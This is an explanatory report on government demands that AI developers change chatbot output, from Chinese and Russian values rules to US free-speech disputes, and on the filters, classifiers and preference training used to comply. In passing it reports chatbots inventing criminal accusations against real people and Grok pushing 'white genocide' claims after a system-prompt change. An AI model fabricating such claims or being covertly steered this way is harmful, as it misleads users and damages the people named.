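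The regulator also ran an enforcement campaign against the misuse of AI. By 2 September 2026 it had removed more than 5.61 million pieces of content and acted against over 49,000 accounts, according to *China cracks down on AI misuse* (2026), a report by the state news agency Xinhua. The companies behind Doubao, Yuanbao, Qwen and Ernie Bot, four of the best-known Chinese chatbots, tightened their review of training data and output. The campaign's declared targets were fabricated information, violent or vulgar material, impersonation and harm to minors, all of which democratic governments also try to limit. It is not clear from the figures how many of the deletions concerned politics.

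### Russia's test of traditional values

Russia already applied a test of values to films. Since 1 March 2026, the authorities can refuse or revoke a film's distribution certificate if the film discredits "traditional Russian spiritual and moral values", and the ban also covers online video, according to Bondarev (2026) in *Federal Law No. 324-FZ extends "traditional values" restrictions to online audiovisual content*. A 2022 presidential decree lists these values, which include patriotism, strong families and historical memory.

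A law that the State Duma passed on 8 July 2026 applies the same values to AI. Xinhua's *Russia passes AI law establishing legal framework for foundation models* (2026) describes the law's two privileged categories of model. For a model to count as "sovereign", a Russian company must develop and fully control it and run it in Russian data centres. A "national" model also needs a Russian developer but may contain foreign open-source components. Both must comply with Russian law and traditional values, and the government may require state information systems and other sensitive sectors to use only these models.

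The law reflects the argument from sovereignty, since it ties control over the model's values to control over who builds it and where it runs. Pepeliaev Group's *The First Dedicated Law Concerning AI* (2026) explains that lawmakers first meant to regulate the entire AI market but narrowed the law to focus on large foundation models. Interfax's *Russian president signs law on developing AI technologies* (2026) gives the threshold as 1 billion parameters, roughly the number of weights. *State Duma adopts draft law on regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), by another law firm, Denuo, describes the adopted text as a framework that works mainly as an incentive.

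In Russia, a developer can volunteer its model for a check by a testing laboratory, and a positive result makes it eligible for state support and government contracts, according to BFM.ru's *В России ИИ можно будет проверить на духовность и нравственность*. A developer that skips the check apparently loses access to these benefits but can still offer its chatbot to the public, whereas a Chinese company in the same position could not legally launch.

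Russia has not yet settled how a laboratory will measure historical memory or patriotism. Tatyana Matveeva, a Kremlin official, said in October that the detailed rules were still being written (Rossiyskaya Gazeta, *Разрабатываются подзаконные акты о духовных ценностях в искусственном интеллекте*, 2026). At the end of November, the digital ministry posted a draft decree on the checks to the government's portal (TV Rain, *Минцифры разработало правила проверки ИИ-моделей в России на соответствие традиционным ценностям*, 2026). The requirements for sovereign and national models start on 1 March 2027. Existing systems are exempt until September 2032 if they keep their data in Russia, so developers have had little to comply with so far.

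### Demands in India, Turkey and Vietnam

India's best-known demand began in February 2024, when a user asked Google's Gemini whether Prime Minister Narendra Modi was a fascist and the chatbot replied that some experts had described his policies that way. Rajeev Chandrasekhar, then a junior technology minister, said the answer violated criminal law and the country's IT Rules, which set the conditions under which online platforms keep their immunity for material from users. Google said that it had acted quickly to fix the problem and that Gemini could be unreliable on political topics.

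In an advisory on 1 March, weeks before a general election, the ministry told platforms to get the government's explicit permission before offering "under-tested" or unreliable models to Indian users, and to make sure their systems did not threaten the electoral process. It warned that those who ignored the advisory could be prosecuted. After startups and investors objected, the ministry issued a new advisory on 15 March, dropping the permission requirement and asking for warning labels instead. Meanwhile, Google restricted Gemini's answers about the election.

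The first advisory's legal force was disputed from the start, so it was closer to informal pressure than to an output order. Protecting an election is a democratic purpose, but the answer that caused the controversy was about the head of the government. No court had examined the advisory before Google changed its product.

On 9 July 2025 a Turkish court in Ankara ordered some of Grok's posts on X to be blocked, after prosecutors said the posts insulted President Recep Tayyip Erdoğan, the republic's founder Mustafa Kemal Atatürk and religious values. The prosecutors relied on the country's internet law, which allows blocking to protect public order. Insulting the president is also a crime in Turkey, punishable by up to four years in prison. xAI said that week that it was removing inappropriate posts, though it was also under pressure over antisemitic posts in English.

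The Turkish order dealt with existing posts, whereas the Hamburg injunction also prohibited repetition. The Turkish case also shows that a court's involvement is not enough to make a limit democratic, because a judge who applies a law against insulting the president protects the person in power, even if the judge follows proper procedure.

Pressure on AI developers in Vietnam builds on older internet law. The Cybersecurity Law of 2018 prohibited propaganda against the state and required online services to delete such material within 24 hours of an official request. An AI developer could add a filter within 24 hours but could hardly fine-tune a model in that time. Ball and Hackemann list Vietnam among the countries where observers have reported state intervention in AI models, or attempts to build models that follow the government's agenda.

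### What counts as public order

The main objection to all these rules is that "public order" has no fixed meaning. A government can apply the phrase to a call for violence, a rumour about a bank or a joke about the president. A developer that cannot predict how officials will interpret the phrase has good reason to block anything doubtful, so a vague rule can suppress far more than the government would openly forbid.

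Supporters reply that every legal system limits some speech and that many of these limits are vague. Germany punishes Holocaust denial, and courts everywhere have to interpret words such as "defamatory". The International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, the main United Nations treaty on the subject, lists public order among the grounds for restricting expression. Ball and Hackemann accept that societies differ on where legitimate speech ends and that a researcher's background affects that judgment.

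This reply answers the view that all political limits are illegitimate, but it does much less to justify the rules described here. The Covenant also requires a restriction to be set out in law and to be necessary, and someone independent has to check whether it is necessary. (China has signed the treaty but never ratified it.) Ball and Hackemann likewise treat violations of internationally recognised rights, including free expression and access to information, as misuse, regardless of local views on acceptable speech.

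The German and Chinese rules also differ in how they treat true statements. In the German defamation cases, a company that could prove its chatbot's factual claim would have had a defence. The Chinese standard lists harm to the national image separately from false information, and makes no exception for accurate statements that cause such harm. A correct account of an official's corruption or a badly handled disaster could therefore violate the standard. A state that wanted only to prevent panic over invented events would not need a rule that covers true statements.

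China has in a sense solved the problem of vagueness for engineers, because its providers must turn each risk to socialist values into keywords and test questions that show quite precisely what to suppress. One of these risks, which combines harm to the national image with threats to national security and interests, requires at least 200 keywords and 50 questions in total. Companies are supposed to update these lists every week, but the standard does not require them to publish the lists. A user can therefore read the prohibition in Article 4 but cannot find out what it currently covers.

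## The view that orders to change AI output are censorship

Chinese users cannot look up which content their chatbots are barred from producing. People who regard output orders as censorship think publishing a list would be little better, since the state would still choose what citizens can read. This view has the most legal support in the United States, where the First Amendment forbids the government from abridging freedom of speech.

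One objection is that once a developer changes its system to obey an output order, the system never produces the suppressed answers, so nobody can show that some of them were true. In a libel case, by contrast, the victim sues after the newspaper has printed the article, so the judge and jury can read it.

An order also limits what users can read. Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future and the Electronic Frontier Foundation (2026), three American advocacy groups, rely on Supreme Court rulings about the right to receive information. In one, from 1965, the Court struck down a law that made the post office hold communist propaganda from abroad until the addressee asked for it in writing. The Court based its decision on the addressees' rights, so the outcome did not depend on whether the foreign publishers had rights. By the same reasoning, users could object to an order to change AI output even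 if a computer program has no right to speak.

Critics worry most about officials deciding what is true. In 2012 the Supreme Court struck down a law against lying about military medals, partly because a general power to punish falsehoods would have no clear limit. The three groups accept that an agency may act against a specific false statement that causes commercial injury, but not that it may require speech in general to be accurate.

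### Prior restraint, viewpoint and coercion

A prior restraint is a government measure that blocks speech in advance, and American courts presume it unconstitutional. In the leading case, from 1931, the Supreme Court overturned an order that had shut down a Minneapolis newspaper for its attacks on local officials. An injunction like the one the Hamburg judges granted before a full hearing would count as a prior restraint in the United States.

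An award of damages after a trial would not require a developer to change its model's output, but a developer that has had to pay for one answer may well choose the same broad filter as a company under an injunction.

Courts are even stricter about viewpoint discrimination, which means favouring one side of an argument. American courts almost never uphold a rule that does this, such as one that bars chatbots from criticising the president. A rule that bars them from discussing candidates would restrict a subject rather than a viewpoint.

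Officials could get around these doctrines if they could get the same result with a threatening letter, so courts distinguish persuasion from coercion. An official may criticise a company and urge it to change, but may not threaten to use legal powers to make it suppress speech that the government could not ban directly. In 1963, the Supreme Court applied this principle to a Rhode Island commission that sent book distributors lists of objectionable titles and reminded them that it could recommend prosecution. The commission had no power to ban a book, but a distributor stopped selling the listed titles, and the Court treated the scheme as censorship.

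The Court returned to the question in *NRA v. Vullo* (2024). The National Rifle Association, a gun-rights organisation, alleged that New York's financial regulator, Maria Vullo, had pressed insurers to stop doing business with it and offered one of them leniency over unrelated violations in return. All nine justices held that this conduct, if the allegations were true, violated the First Amendment. Judges in such cases consider the official's tone, the official's power over the company, any mention of consequences and how the company understood the message. The victory had limited practical value for the NRA because an appeals court held in 2025 that Vullo was immune from damages.

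### Whether a chatbot's answer is protected speech

Courts have not settled whether AI output counts as speech, so the three groups argue by analogy. The Supreme Court gave video games full protection in 2011, although what appears on the screen depends on the player. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), it held that social media platforms express themselves when they select and arrange other people's posts. The groups reason that a developer makes similar choices when it trains and instructs a model.

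The analogy works well for a deliberate policy, such as a developer's decision that its model should not rank politicians, but it is weaker for a criminal record that the model invented and nobody at the company chose. The majority in *Moody* left open how to treat feeds that respond only to users' behaviour. In a separate opinion, Justice Amy Coney Barrett questioned whether the Constitution protects a decision that a company has handed to an AI system.

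In May 2025, a federal judge in Florida declined to treat a chatbot's output as speech at an early stage of a lawsuit against the chatbot company Character.AI over a teenager's suicide. But she let the company rely on its users' right to receive information. The parties later settled, so no appeals court reviewed her reasoning. The users' right is probably the safer argument for AI companies, because it does not require a court to decide who, if anyone, is speaking.

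### Missouri's letters about a ranking of presidents

In July 2025 Andrew Bailey, then attorney general of Missouri, threatened Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Meta with a consumer protection claim. Someone had asked their chatbots to rank the last five presidents from best to worst on antisemitism, and Bailey complained that Donald Trump came last, though Microsoft's chatbot had reportedly declined to rank them. Platformer's *The campaign to make it illegal for ChatGPT to criticize Trump* quotes the letters, in which Bailey called the replies "deeply misleading answers to a straightforward historical question". He argued that the companies had promised undistorted facts and failed to provide them. He also demanded all documents about suppressing or down-ranking any input to produce a "curated response", a request that could cover nearly everything a company has written about training its model.

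A ranking of presidents is an opinion, so no fact can prove it false. Bailey objected to this one because of who it put last, which makes the case a very clear example of viewpoint discrimination. The letters also look coercive under *Vullo*, since Bailey had the power to investigate the companies and threatened to use it. Genevieve Lakier, a First Amendment scholar at the University of Chicago, told Platformer that an attorney general cannot use the threat of a consumer protection case to change how companies' products rank the president.

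Bailey had earlier argued the other side. He was a lead plaintiff in *Murthy v. Missouri*, in which Missouri and Louisiana accused the federal government of pressing social networks to remove posts about COVID-19 and vaccines. In 2024 the Supreme Court held that the plaintiffs had no right to sue because they had not shown that the government's pressure had harmed them. That ruling would make it hard for chatbot users to challenge letters like Bailey's. They would have to show that the model would have answered differently if the attorney general had not written, and only the company has the evidence.

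The companies could have brought the challenge themselves, but none appears to have done so. OpenAI, Meta and Microsoft declined to comment or did not respond when Platformer asked. Evelyn Douek of Stanford Law School said the formal rule matters little when companies have political reasons to appease officials. Bailey left for the FBI that September, and no lawsuit over the rankings appears to have followed. It is unclear whether any company changed its model, so the letters are better evidence that Bailey tried to pressure the companies than that he succeeded.

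Senators Ted Cruz and Ron Wyden introduced the JAWBONE Act in June 2026. According to the three groups, the bill would let people sue federal officials who coerce AI providers into adding, altering or removing generated speech. It would not have covered Bailey, who was a state official.

### Senator Blackburn and the withdrawal of Gemma

Senator Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee had a much better complaint. At the end of October 2025 she wrote to Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, about Gemma, a family of open-weight models. When asked whether she had been accused of rape, Gemma had produced a story about a 1987 campaign for the state senate. In it, a state trooper said she had pressured him to get prescription drugs for her and that their relationship included non-consensual acts. Nobody had made such an accusation, her campaign was in 1998, and the links in the answer did not support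 the story. Blackburn called the story defamation and told Google to shut Gemma down until the company could control it.

Within days Google removed Gemma from AI Studio, a website where developers try out its models. The company said it had never intended Gemma as a consumer tool for factual questions. Developers could still reach Gemma through Google's programming interface, and anyone who had downloaded the weights could keep using them. The removal stopped Gemma from repeating the false accusation on AI Studio, but it also withdrew every other answer Gemma gave there and left the model itself unchanged.

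Blackburn's complaint resembles Campact's more than Bailey's, because she objected to a false factual claim about a named person. But she also had political influence over the company. Shortly before writing her letter, she had raised AI defamation with a Google executive at a Senate hearing about government pressure on technology companies. In the letter, she accused Google of a pattern of bias against conservatives.

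A court would probably still treat the letter as persuasion. A single senator cannot fine or prosecute Google, and that kind of direct power matters under *Vullo*. Critics of censorship have a stronger objection to the result, since the informal pressure suppressed more than a narrow output order would have. A judge who had heard the case could have prohibited the accusation and left the rest of the service alone.

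### The Federal Trade Commission's case against "steering"

The most ambitious of these American demands comes from officials who say they are resisting censorship. On 11 December 2025 President Trump signed Executive Order 14365, which aims to limit state regulation of AI. He singled out a Colorado law against algorithmic discrimination, meaning automated decisions that disadvantage people because of traits such as race or sex. According to the order, the law could "force AI models to produce false results". Trump gave the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer protection law, 90 days to explain when federal law overrides state laws that require changes to a model's "truthful outputs".

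The Commission missed the deadline by almost four months. On 1 July 2026 it released a proposed policy statement, which both of its commissioners had approved, and invited comments until the end of the month (announced in FTC, 2026). The FTC's *Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) was still a proposal in the official record at the end of August, and the Commission appears not to have issued a final version by early December.

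The Commission bases its argument on Section 5 of the FTC Act, which prohibits deceptive business practices. It says AI companies tell customers, through their advertising and the nature of the product, that their systems try to give the best answer to whatever the user asks. Users rely on this, and Consumer Financial Services Law Monitor's *FTC Proposes Policy Statement on AI Accuracy and Ideological Manipulation* (2026) reports the Commission's figure that people accept AI output without checking it more than 90 per cent of the time. The Commission concludes that a company misleads users if it secretly trains its model to serve an ideological goal. Its example is a developer that changes a factual answer to correct what the developer sees as "historical injustices".

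Errors caused by the technology's limits do not count as deception under this theory. A company can also avoid liability by disclosing its aims, according to Arnold & Porter's *FTC’s Proposed Policy Statement on AI Accuracy and Preemption of State AI Laws* (2026), but a line in the terms of service may not be enough. Obeying a state law is no excuse, because the Commission argues that a state law requiring a company to deceive its customers conflicts with Section 5 and that federal law overrides it to that extent.

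On this view, the Commission is protecting users from state governments that tamper with the answers they receive. Its theory could even apply to Bailey's letters. Inside Privacy's *FTC Seeks Comment on Proposed Policy Statement Addressing AI Accuracy* (2026) lists changes made under political or public pressure among the Commission's concerns. Quietly moving Trump up a chatbot's ranking to satisfy an attorney general would seem to be such a change.

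### The Commission as judge of accuracy

Kevin Moriarty, who advised a former FTC chair, points out in *The FTC Statement on AI Bias Lacks Conviction* (Moriarty, 2026) that, strictly speaking, the proposal does not tell any model what to say. Its legal analysis covers what companies claim about their models, so a developer could build a deliberately progressive chatbot as long as it did not misrepresent the chatbot's politics. But the Commission finds an implied promise of neutrality in AI marketing generally, so a company that says nothing about its chatbot's politics could still face a deception case.

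Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future and the Electronic Frontier Foundation argue that this makes the Commission the judge of accuracy. They compare the policy to an agency announcing that newspapers implicitly promise to tell the truth, and that any paper with an undisclosed ideological aim must change its editing or print a disclaimer that satisfies the agency. The comparison is persuasive for political questions, because developers have no neutral version of a model to return to.

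The groups also accuse the Commission of viewpoint discrimination. Its examples of distortion include correcting historical injustices and promoting "so-called 'equity'", both of which are goals of one side of American politics. A later Commission with different views could use the same theory against a model's answers on climate science or vaccines.

The Commission would probably reply that the First Amendment does not protect misleading commercial claims. That is a good answer if a company has broken a specific promise, such as never to train its model on political questions, but it is much less convincing for slogans. Sayyed (2026), in comments from the think tank TechFreedom, classes lines such as "Like an expert in your pocket" as puffery, the legal term for exaggeration that ordinary customers do not take seriously. Fentonmiller (2026), in *The FTC's National Nanny Returns*, objects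 that the Commission identifies no false advertisement or deceived consumer. The International Center for Law & Economics, which examined what the major providers tell their customers, also doubts that the Commission has a viable basis for enforcement.

The groups go too far, though, when they call the proposal a prior restraint. The Rhode Island commission named particular books, whereas the FTC has named no forbidden answer and would still have to prove deception in a specific case. The danger is that a company will change its model to avoid an expensive investigation, in which case no judge would examine the FTC's theory.

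The groups instead suggest requiring companies to publish their system prompts. This would reveal some steering without forcing a company to describe its own values as a departure from accuracy. But it would not reveal anything the developer had built in through fine-tuning, including the secret training that the Commission says it fears.

### Whether obeying a state law can deceive anyone

In *Comments of the Electronic Privacy Information Center* (2026), EPIC disputes the other half of the Commission's theory. A practice is deceptive only if it is likely to mislead a reasonable consumer, and EPIC argues that reasonable consumers expect companies to obey the law. Someone who applies for a job or a loan expects the software not to discriminate, so a company that adjusts its system to prevent discrimination gives applicants what they expect.

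This argument is strong for long-established duties, such as the ban on racial discrimination in lending, but weaker for an unusual rule in one state that changes a company's answers everywhere. A user in Ohio would hardly expect a Colorado statute to affect a reply about history, so the Commission could reasonably ask the company to mention that effect.

Even then, the Colorado statute would remain in force. Moriarty points out that a company could comply with both laws by making the change and telling its users. The usual test for a conflict between state and federal law is therefore hard to meet. A policy statement also cannot override a state law by itself. Jung (2026) argues in *The FTC's AI Preemption Authority is Limited* that the Commission would need a formal rule, which could take years to make. In 2010 a federal appeals court rejected a similar attempt by the Federal Communications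 Commission to enforce its internet policy statement against the cable company Comcast.

Colorado is also a poor example for the Commission. *Trump administration targets state AI laws over ideology* (Sequeira, 2026) reports that the state had already repealed the rules at the centre of the dispute. Colorado enacted a replacement law in May 2026, which takes effect on 1 January 2027. The new law covers automated systems that influence decisions on matters such as jobs, housing, loans and health care. It excludes systems not intended for such uses, so it would have little bearing on what a general chatbot says about politics.

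### Each side accuses the other of requiring falsehoods

According to the Commission, states push developers to replace true answers with ideologically acceptable ones. The National Consumer Law Center, which represents low-income consumers, argues in *Proposed Policy Would Create Confusion and Reduce Compliance with Antidiscrimination Laws* that the Commission itself perpetuates the errors already in AI systems, because it wrongly treats any attempt to correct bias as a loss of accuracy. The three groups add that the present administration disputes established facts. The White House maintains that the 2020 election, which Joe Biden won, was stolen, and the CDC, the federal health agency, no longer accepts the finding that vaccines do not cause autism.

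Part of this disagreement is about what a system should be accurate about. Suppose a company's managers used to reject qualified women, and the company trains a hiring model on their decisions. The model will give women low scores. These scores may accurately predict what the managers would have decided, but they are poor estimates of who would do the job well. Correcting them makes the model worse at predicting the managers' decisions and better at estimating job performance. Jung expects Colorado to defend its law in much this way, as a measure against distortions already in the data.

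A correction can also introduce a falsehood. Google's Gemini once generated inaccurate pictures of America's founding fathers as Black men. This is a real problem that the Commission can cite, but Jung notes that such results came from the companies' own training decisions. He found no state law in effect in February 2026 that required ideological bias. An argument for overriding state laws needs an example of a falsehood that a state caused.

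### The reply from those who defend orders

Defenders of output orders answer that the First Amendment has never protected proven defamation. They argue that a judge can hear both sides, find a damaging statement false and prohibit its repetition without choosing between political opinions. In 2007, in a case about a woman who kept accusing a neighbourhood bar of crimes, California's Supreme Court held that a court may prohibit a person from repeating statements that it has found defamatory at trial. Other American courts are divided on whether such injunctions are lawful.

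This reply largely answers the objection about officials deciding what is true, because a judge rules on a specific claim after seeing evidence, and the loser can appeal. It does not support Bailey, because a trial could not have shown that his preferred ranking was correct. It also does not fully justify the German injunctions, which came before a final judgment. Critics also fear that a power over proven falsehoods will later spread to political opinions, and whether it does will depend on how governments use it.

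The defenders also argue that refusing all orders leaves the choice to the company's owner. Grok is the obvious example. In 2025 it brought up "white genocide" in South Africa in unrelated conversations, and after a later update it praised Elon Musk extravagantly. The three groups mention these episodes because they resemble the hidden steering the Commission says it wants to stop, yet the Commission took no action against xAI. The groups expect it to act instead against Anthropic, which Trump has called a "radical left, woke company". Their suspicion is reasonable, but Trump made that remark in a dispute about military use of Anthropic's models, so it is weak evidence of how the Commission would enforce a consumer protection policy.

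The groups propose competition as the answer to powerful owners. In *Moody*, the Supreme Court held that the government may not correct the balance of private speech, even if a few companies dominate it. The Commission can still use competition law against those companies, and users who dislike one chatbot's politics can switch to another. But switching does not help someone a chatbot falsely accuses of a crime, because other people will keep asking that chatbot about them.

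## Whether filters and further training can stop a given output

When a chatbot keeps accusing someone of a crime, that person needs the developer to change its answers. Without retraining the model or using unlearning, the developer can add filters, change the system prompt, set limits by country, fine-tune the model or edit single facts in it. Each method makes the answer rarer, but none guarantees that it will never appear again.

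### ChatGPT's blocked names

The crudest filter is a keyword list, which ChatGPT has used to block certain names. In late November 2024, users noticed that ChatGPT broke off whenever the name "David Mayer" came up. The technology news site 404 Media found that any prompt containing that name or either of two others produced an error message and ended the chat. Ars Technica's *Certain names make ChatGPT grind to a halt, and we know why* (2024) listed five names that were still blocked in early December: Brian Hood, Jonathan Turley, Jonathan Zittrain, David Faber and Guido Scorza.

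OpenAI may have started blocking names after a legal threat. In 2023 Hood, an Australian mayor, gave the company 28 days to deal with ChatGPT's false claim that he had gone to prison for bribery, when he had in fact exposed the wrongdoing. OpenAI agreed that April to filter out the false statements, and Ars Technica suspects that his was the first blocked name. A lawsuit did not guarantee a block, since Mark Walters was suing OpenAI at the time and his name was not blocked. Turley, a law professor whom ChatGPT had falsely linked to sexual harassment, had his name blocked without suing.

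OpenAI told Zittrain, a Harvard law professor, that it blocked very few names, and did so either because of privacy requests or because the model kept inventing things about the person. He reported this in an Atlantic article that the Berkman Klein Center (2025) reprinted. Zittrain had never complained, but OpenAI had spot-checked several professors' names in about 2023 and added his to the filter after seeing what the model made up. The filter dated from early that year and had hardly changed since, though OpenAI said it wanted to build something more refined.

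The block appeared to be a separate step applied after the model had composed its answer. When Zittrain asked who had founded the Berkman Klein Center, ChatGPT named two of his colleagues and left him out, so the filter suppressed a true and harmless fact. But it did not block his name when it included a middle initial, so a false claim about him could still have appeared in that form. The block also did not apply to OpenAI's programming interface, which other companies use to build products. A person who had obtained a promise from OpenAI was therefore protected on ChatGPT but not necessarily in an app that ran on the same model.

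Blocking these names mainly harmed other people who shared them. Hundreds or thousands of people may be called David Mayer, and a teacher with a student of that name could not have used ChatGPT to sort the class list. According to the Deccan Herald, OpenAI said that one of its tools had flagged the name for privacy protection by mistake. OpenAI removed the block within about a week of the first complaints. Other people called Brian Hood or David Faber had to wait longer for their names to be unblocked, and they could not tell from the error message why ChatGPT had stopped.

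Techdirt's *The Curious Case Of ChatGPT's Banned Names* describes blocking names as perhaps the cheapest way to avoid nuisance legal threats, but neither scalable nor sensible. Adding a name takes minutes, so the engineering scales well enough, but each new name also removes every true statement about that person and about everyone who shares the name. Scorza, an Italian data protection official, had asked OpenAI to delete his personal data, and the company apparently responded by blocking his name. That kept him out of ChatGPT's answers without deleting anything from the weights.

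### An instruction in the system prompt

A developer could instead add a line to the system prompt, such as "Do not say that Campact receives federal money; private donations fund it." Such an instruction covers paraphrases and translations that a word list would miss, and the model can still discuss Campact's campaigns.

Bogen and colleagues note that such instructions may or may not work. If a search returns a page that repeats the false claim, the page conflicts with the instruction, and the model may follow the page. The instruction can also affect unrelated conversations. When Grok brought up "white genocide" in conversations about other topics in 2025, xAI blamed an unauthorised change to the system prompt.

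One such line does little harm, but a developer subject to thousands of orders would have to add thousands of lines to every conversation, including unrelated ones such as requests for recipes. The developer also may not write the prompt. Zittrain points out that when Microsoft builds OpenAI's technology into Bing, Microsoft may supply the instructions. An order against OpenAI alone would not cover those instructions.

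### Classifiers that check questions and answers

A classifier is a second model trained to sort text into categories, here allowed and forbidden. The developer writes rules, collects or generates examples of both, and trains the classifier on them. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026) describes an open-weight classifier whose training data pairs the harmful examples in each category with harmless ones close to the boundary. That classifier returns only a safe or unsafe verdict and the most likely category.

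For the Hamburg order, the forbidden examples would include many phrasings of the claim that taxpayers finance Campact, and the harmless ones would include denials of the claim and reports about the order. A well-trained classifier can often tell the two kinds apart, which a keyword list can hardly do.

The most detailed recent error rates come from Anthropic, whose classifiers screen for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. According to Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, the first version required 23.7 per cent more computation and made the model refuse 0.38 per cent more harmless queries. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes its two-stage successor. A simple formula called a probe checks numbers that the main model already computes as it writes, which adds almost no computation. The probe passes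 about 5.5 per cent of conversations to a small language model that reads the question and answer together. The system then combines the two scores to decide whether to block. A false alarm from the probe therefore usually uses some extra computing time but doesn't cause a refusal.

The company ran the new system on real Claude traffic from 1 December 2025 to 1 January 2026 without acting on its verdicts. It would have refused 0.05 per cent of queries. The researchers compared it with three earlier designs:

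| Design | Computing cost (older filter = 100) | Serious failures per 1,000 test attacks | Real queries refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Older filter, checking questions and answers separately | 100 | 0.019 | 0.073% |
| One classifier reading both together | 150 | 0.009 | 0.038% |
| Small classifier first, larger one second | 28 | 0.009 | 0.036% |
| Probe first, combined check second | 3.5 | 0.005 | 0.050% |

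The last design uses by far the least compute and failed least often under attack, though it refuses slightly more queries than the two before it. Anthropic estimates that it needs roughly 1 per cent of the compute used to run the main model, and advertises an 87 per cent drop in refusals from the original 0.38 per cent. The drop is only about a third when measured against the version of the older filter that Cunningham and colleagues tested. Still, the last design would have wrongly refused at most 0.05 per cent of queries.

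*Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Anthropic, 2026) describes a newer classifier that at first blocked almost all biology queries. Anthropic had worked on these weapons topics for years, but it chose this broad block when it launched its model Claude Fable 5 because it feared that the model could help someone build a biological weapon. People who asked about a lab result or a symptom got a less capable model. Over several weeks, Anthropic rewrote the classifier's rules, consulted experts, produced new training data and retrained the classifier. The update reduced biology-related blocks by about 85 per cent, though some harmless questions still trigger the classifier, and Anthropic still deliberately blocks professional drug research.

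A developer that must obey an injunction at once would probably also start with a broad block on the first day and introduce a narrower classifier weeks later. Anthropic could justify the broad block by pointing to a possible catastrophe, a justification a court would not have in a case about a false sentence on an association's funding.

The developer also has to decide what the user sees after a block. *Claude’s Benchmark Problems* reports that flagged prompts never reached Fable 5. Anthropic's own apps sent them to an older model, while the programming interface returned a refusal. Switching to a weaker model makes sense for dangerous knowledge, because it can give less help, but it would be a poor way to prevent false claims about people, since a weaker model may well invent more of them.

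### Why a rare claim is hard to filter

Suppose a chatbot receives 10 million questions a day and 1 in 10,000 of them would lead it to make a banned claim. That makes 1,000 banned answers a day. A filter that catches 99 per cent of them still lets 10 through.

Suppose the filter also wrongly blocks 0.5 per cent of the other 9,999,000 answers, or 49,995 lawful answers a day. Of its 50,985 blocks, only 990 are correct, which is about 2 per cent. Lawful answers outnumber banned ones by almost 10,000 to one, so even a small error rate produces far more wrong blocks than right ones.

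If the error rate were cut to 0.05 per cent, the level in Anthropic's trial, the filter would still wrongly block about 5,000 lawful answers a day, and about one block in six would be correct. For half the blocks to be correct, the filter could wrongly block no more than about 0.01 per cent of lawful answers.

Running the classifier on fewer answers helps much more. If the order concerns one person, the system can first pick out the answers that mention that person and classify only those. The figures below are based on an assumed 20,000 such answers a day, including all 1,000 banned ones.

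| Answers checked | Lawful answers wrongly blocked | Number per day | Share of blocks that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 10 million | 0.5% | 49,995 | 2% |
| All 10 million | 0.05% | about 5,000 | 17% |
| 20,000 that mention the person | 0.5% | 95 | 91% |
| 20,000 that mention the person | 10% | 1,900 | 34% |

The last row may be closer to reality than the third. Lawful answers about a person resemble the banned claim much more than answers about cooking do, so the classifier will confuse them with it more often. The check also misses any answer that describes the person without using the name. All the wrongly blocked answers are now about one person or organisation.

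The ten banned answers that get past the filter each day add up to 3,650 a year. German courts fine only those who are at fault, so a developer that filters carefully might avoid fines for most of them. An order that allowed no failures at all would push the developer to lower the filter's threshold, which would block a few more banned answers but many more lawful ones.

### Limits by country

Developers usually run the same model weights for users everywhere, so a restriction that applies in only one country has to be built into the system around the model. That system estimates a user's location from their internet address, account details or payment data, and applies a filter or instruction only to users in that country. Once a company has built this system, adding another country takes little longer than writing the filter for it.

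Limiting a filter to users in one country keeps that state's rule from restricting what people elsewhere can read. The limit fails when the system gets a user's location wrong, and it wrongly restricts visitors and foreign reporters in the country. It also doesn't protect a claimant's reputation abroad. Google could not have satisfied the Munich court this way, because the judges refused to confine their ban to Germany.

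A user's language is a poor guide to their location. A block on German answers would also affect users in Austria and much of Switzerland, but it wouldn't cover English answers in Berlin. Models can also behave differently in different languages even when no state has ordered it and no developer has built it in. Ball and Hackemann cite studies in which Western models gave censored answers when users wrote in Simplified Chinese. This is probably because Chinese authorities had already shaped much of the training text available in that language. A Chinese speaker in Canada may therefore receive answers affected by Chinese controls from a company that never agreed to apply them.

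Users can't easily detect a limit that applies only in certain countries, because each user sees the system from one place. In December 2024, Zittrain got straightforward accounts of the 1989 Tiananmen Square massacre from ChatGPT, Grok and Claude, but he noted that the answers could in theory vary by person or region.

### Training a model to prefer another answer

In refusal training, the developer collects questions that would draw the unwanted content, pairs each with a refusal or a correct answer, and fine-tunes the model on these pairs. *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) introduced a widely used technique in which each training example consists of a question, a preferred answer and a rejected answer. For the Hamburg order, the question could be "Who pays for Campact?", the preferred answer "Private donors" and the rejected answer "Mostly the federal government".

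*A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) sets out the mathematics. Let p₀(y|x) be the probability that the original model gives answer y to question x, and p(y|x) the probability after training. Let r(x, y) be a score for how good the answer is. If training should raise the score without moving the model too far from its original behaviour, the best possible result is

p(y|x) = p₀(y|x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

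Here β sets how strongly the method discourages change, and Z(x) makes the probabilities add up to 1. Solving for the score gives

r(x, y) = β · log(p(y|x) / p₀(y|x)) + β · log Z(x)

The method assumes that people prefer w to l with probability σ(r(x, w) − r(x, l)), where σ turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. Z(x) is the same for both answers, so it drops out when one score is subtracted from the other. Training then minimises

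L = −log σ( β · log(p(w|x) / p₀(w|x)) − β · log(p(l|x) / p₀(l|x)) )

averaged over all examples. The developer does not need to train a separate model to score answers, which earlier methods required.

Before training, p equals p₀, so L is about 0.69. If β is 0.1 and training raises the correct answer's probability from 5 to 50 per cent and cuts the false one's from 20 to 2 per cent, L falls to about 0.49. The training has worked well, but one user in 50 still reads the false claim. Further training can shrink that share, but the formula never forces it to zero.

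The other 48 per cent of answers in this example are neither w nor l. The formula rewards only a wider gap between the two listed answers, so the model might start saying that the city of Hamburg pays for Campact. To prevent this, the developer has to train the model on many questions and many wrong answers, then test it on wordings not used in training. This usually takes days or weeks, far longer than editing a system prompt.

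*Direct Preference Optimization* reports results similar to or better than earlier, more complicated methods. It leaves open how well the trained behaviour carries over to inputs unlike the training examples. Complying with an output order depends on this, because users will phrase the question in ways that no engineer anticipated.

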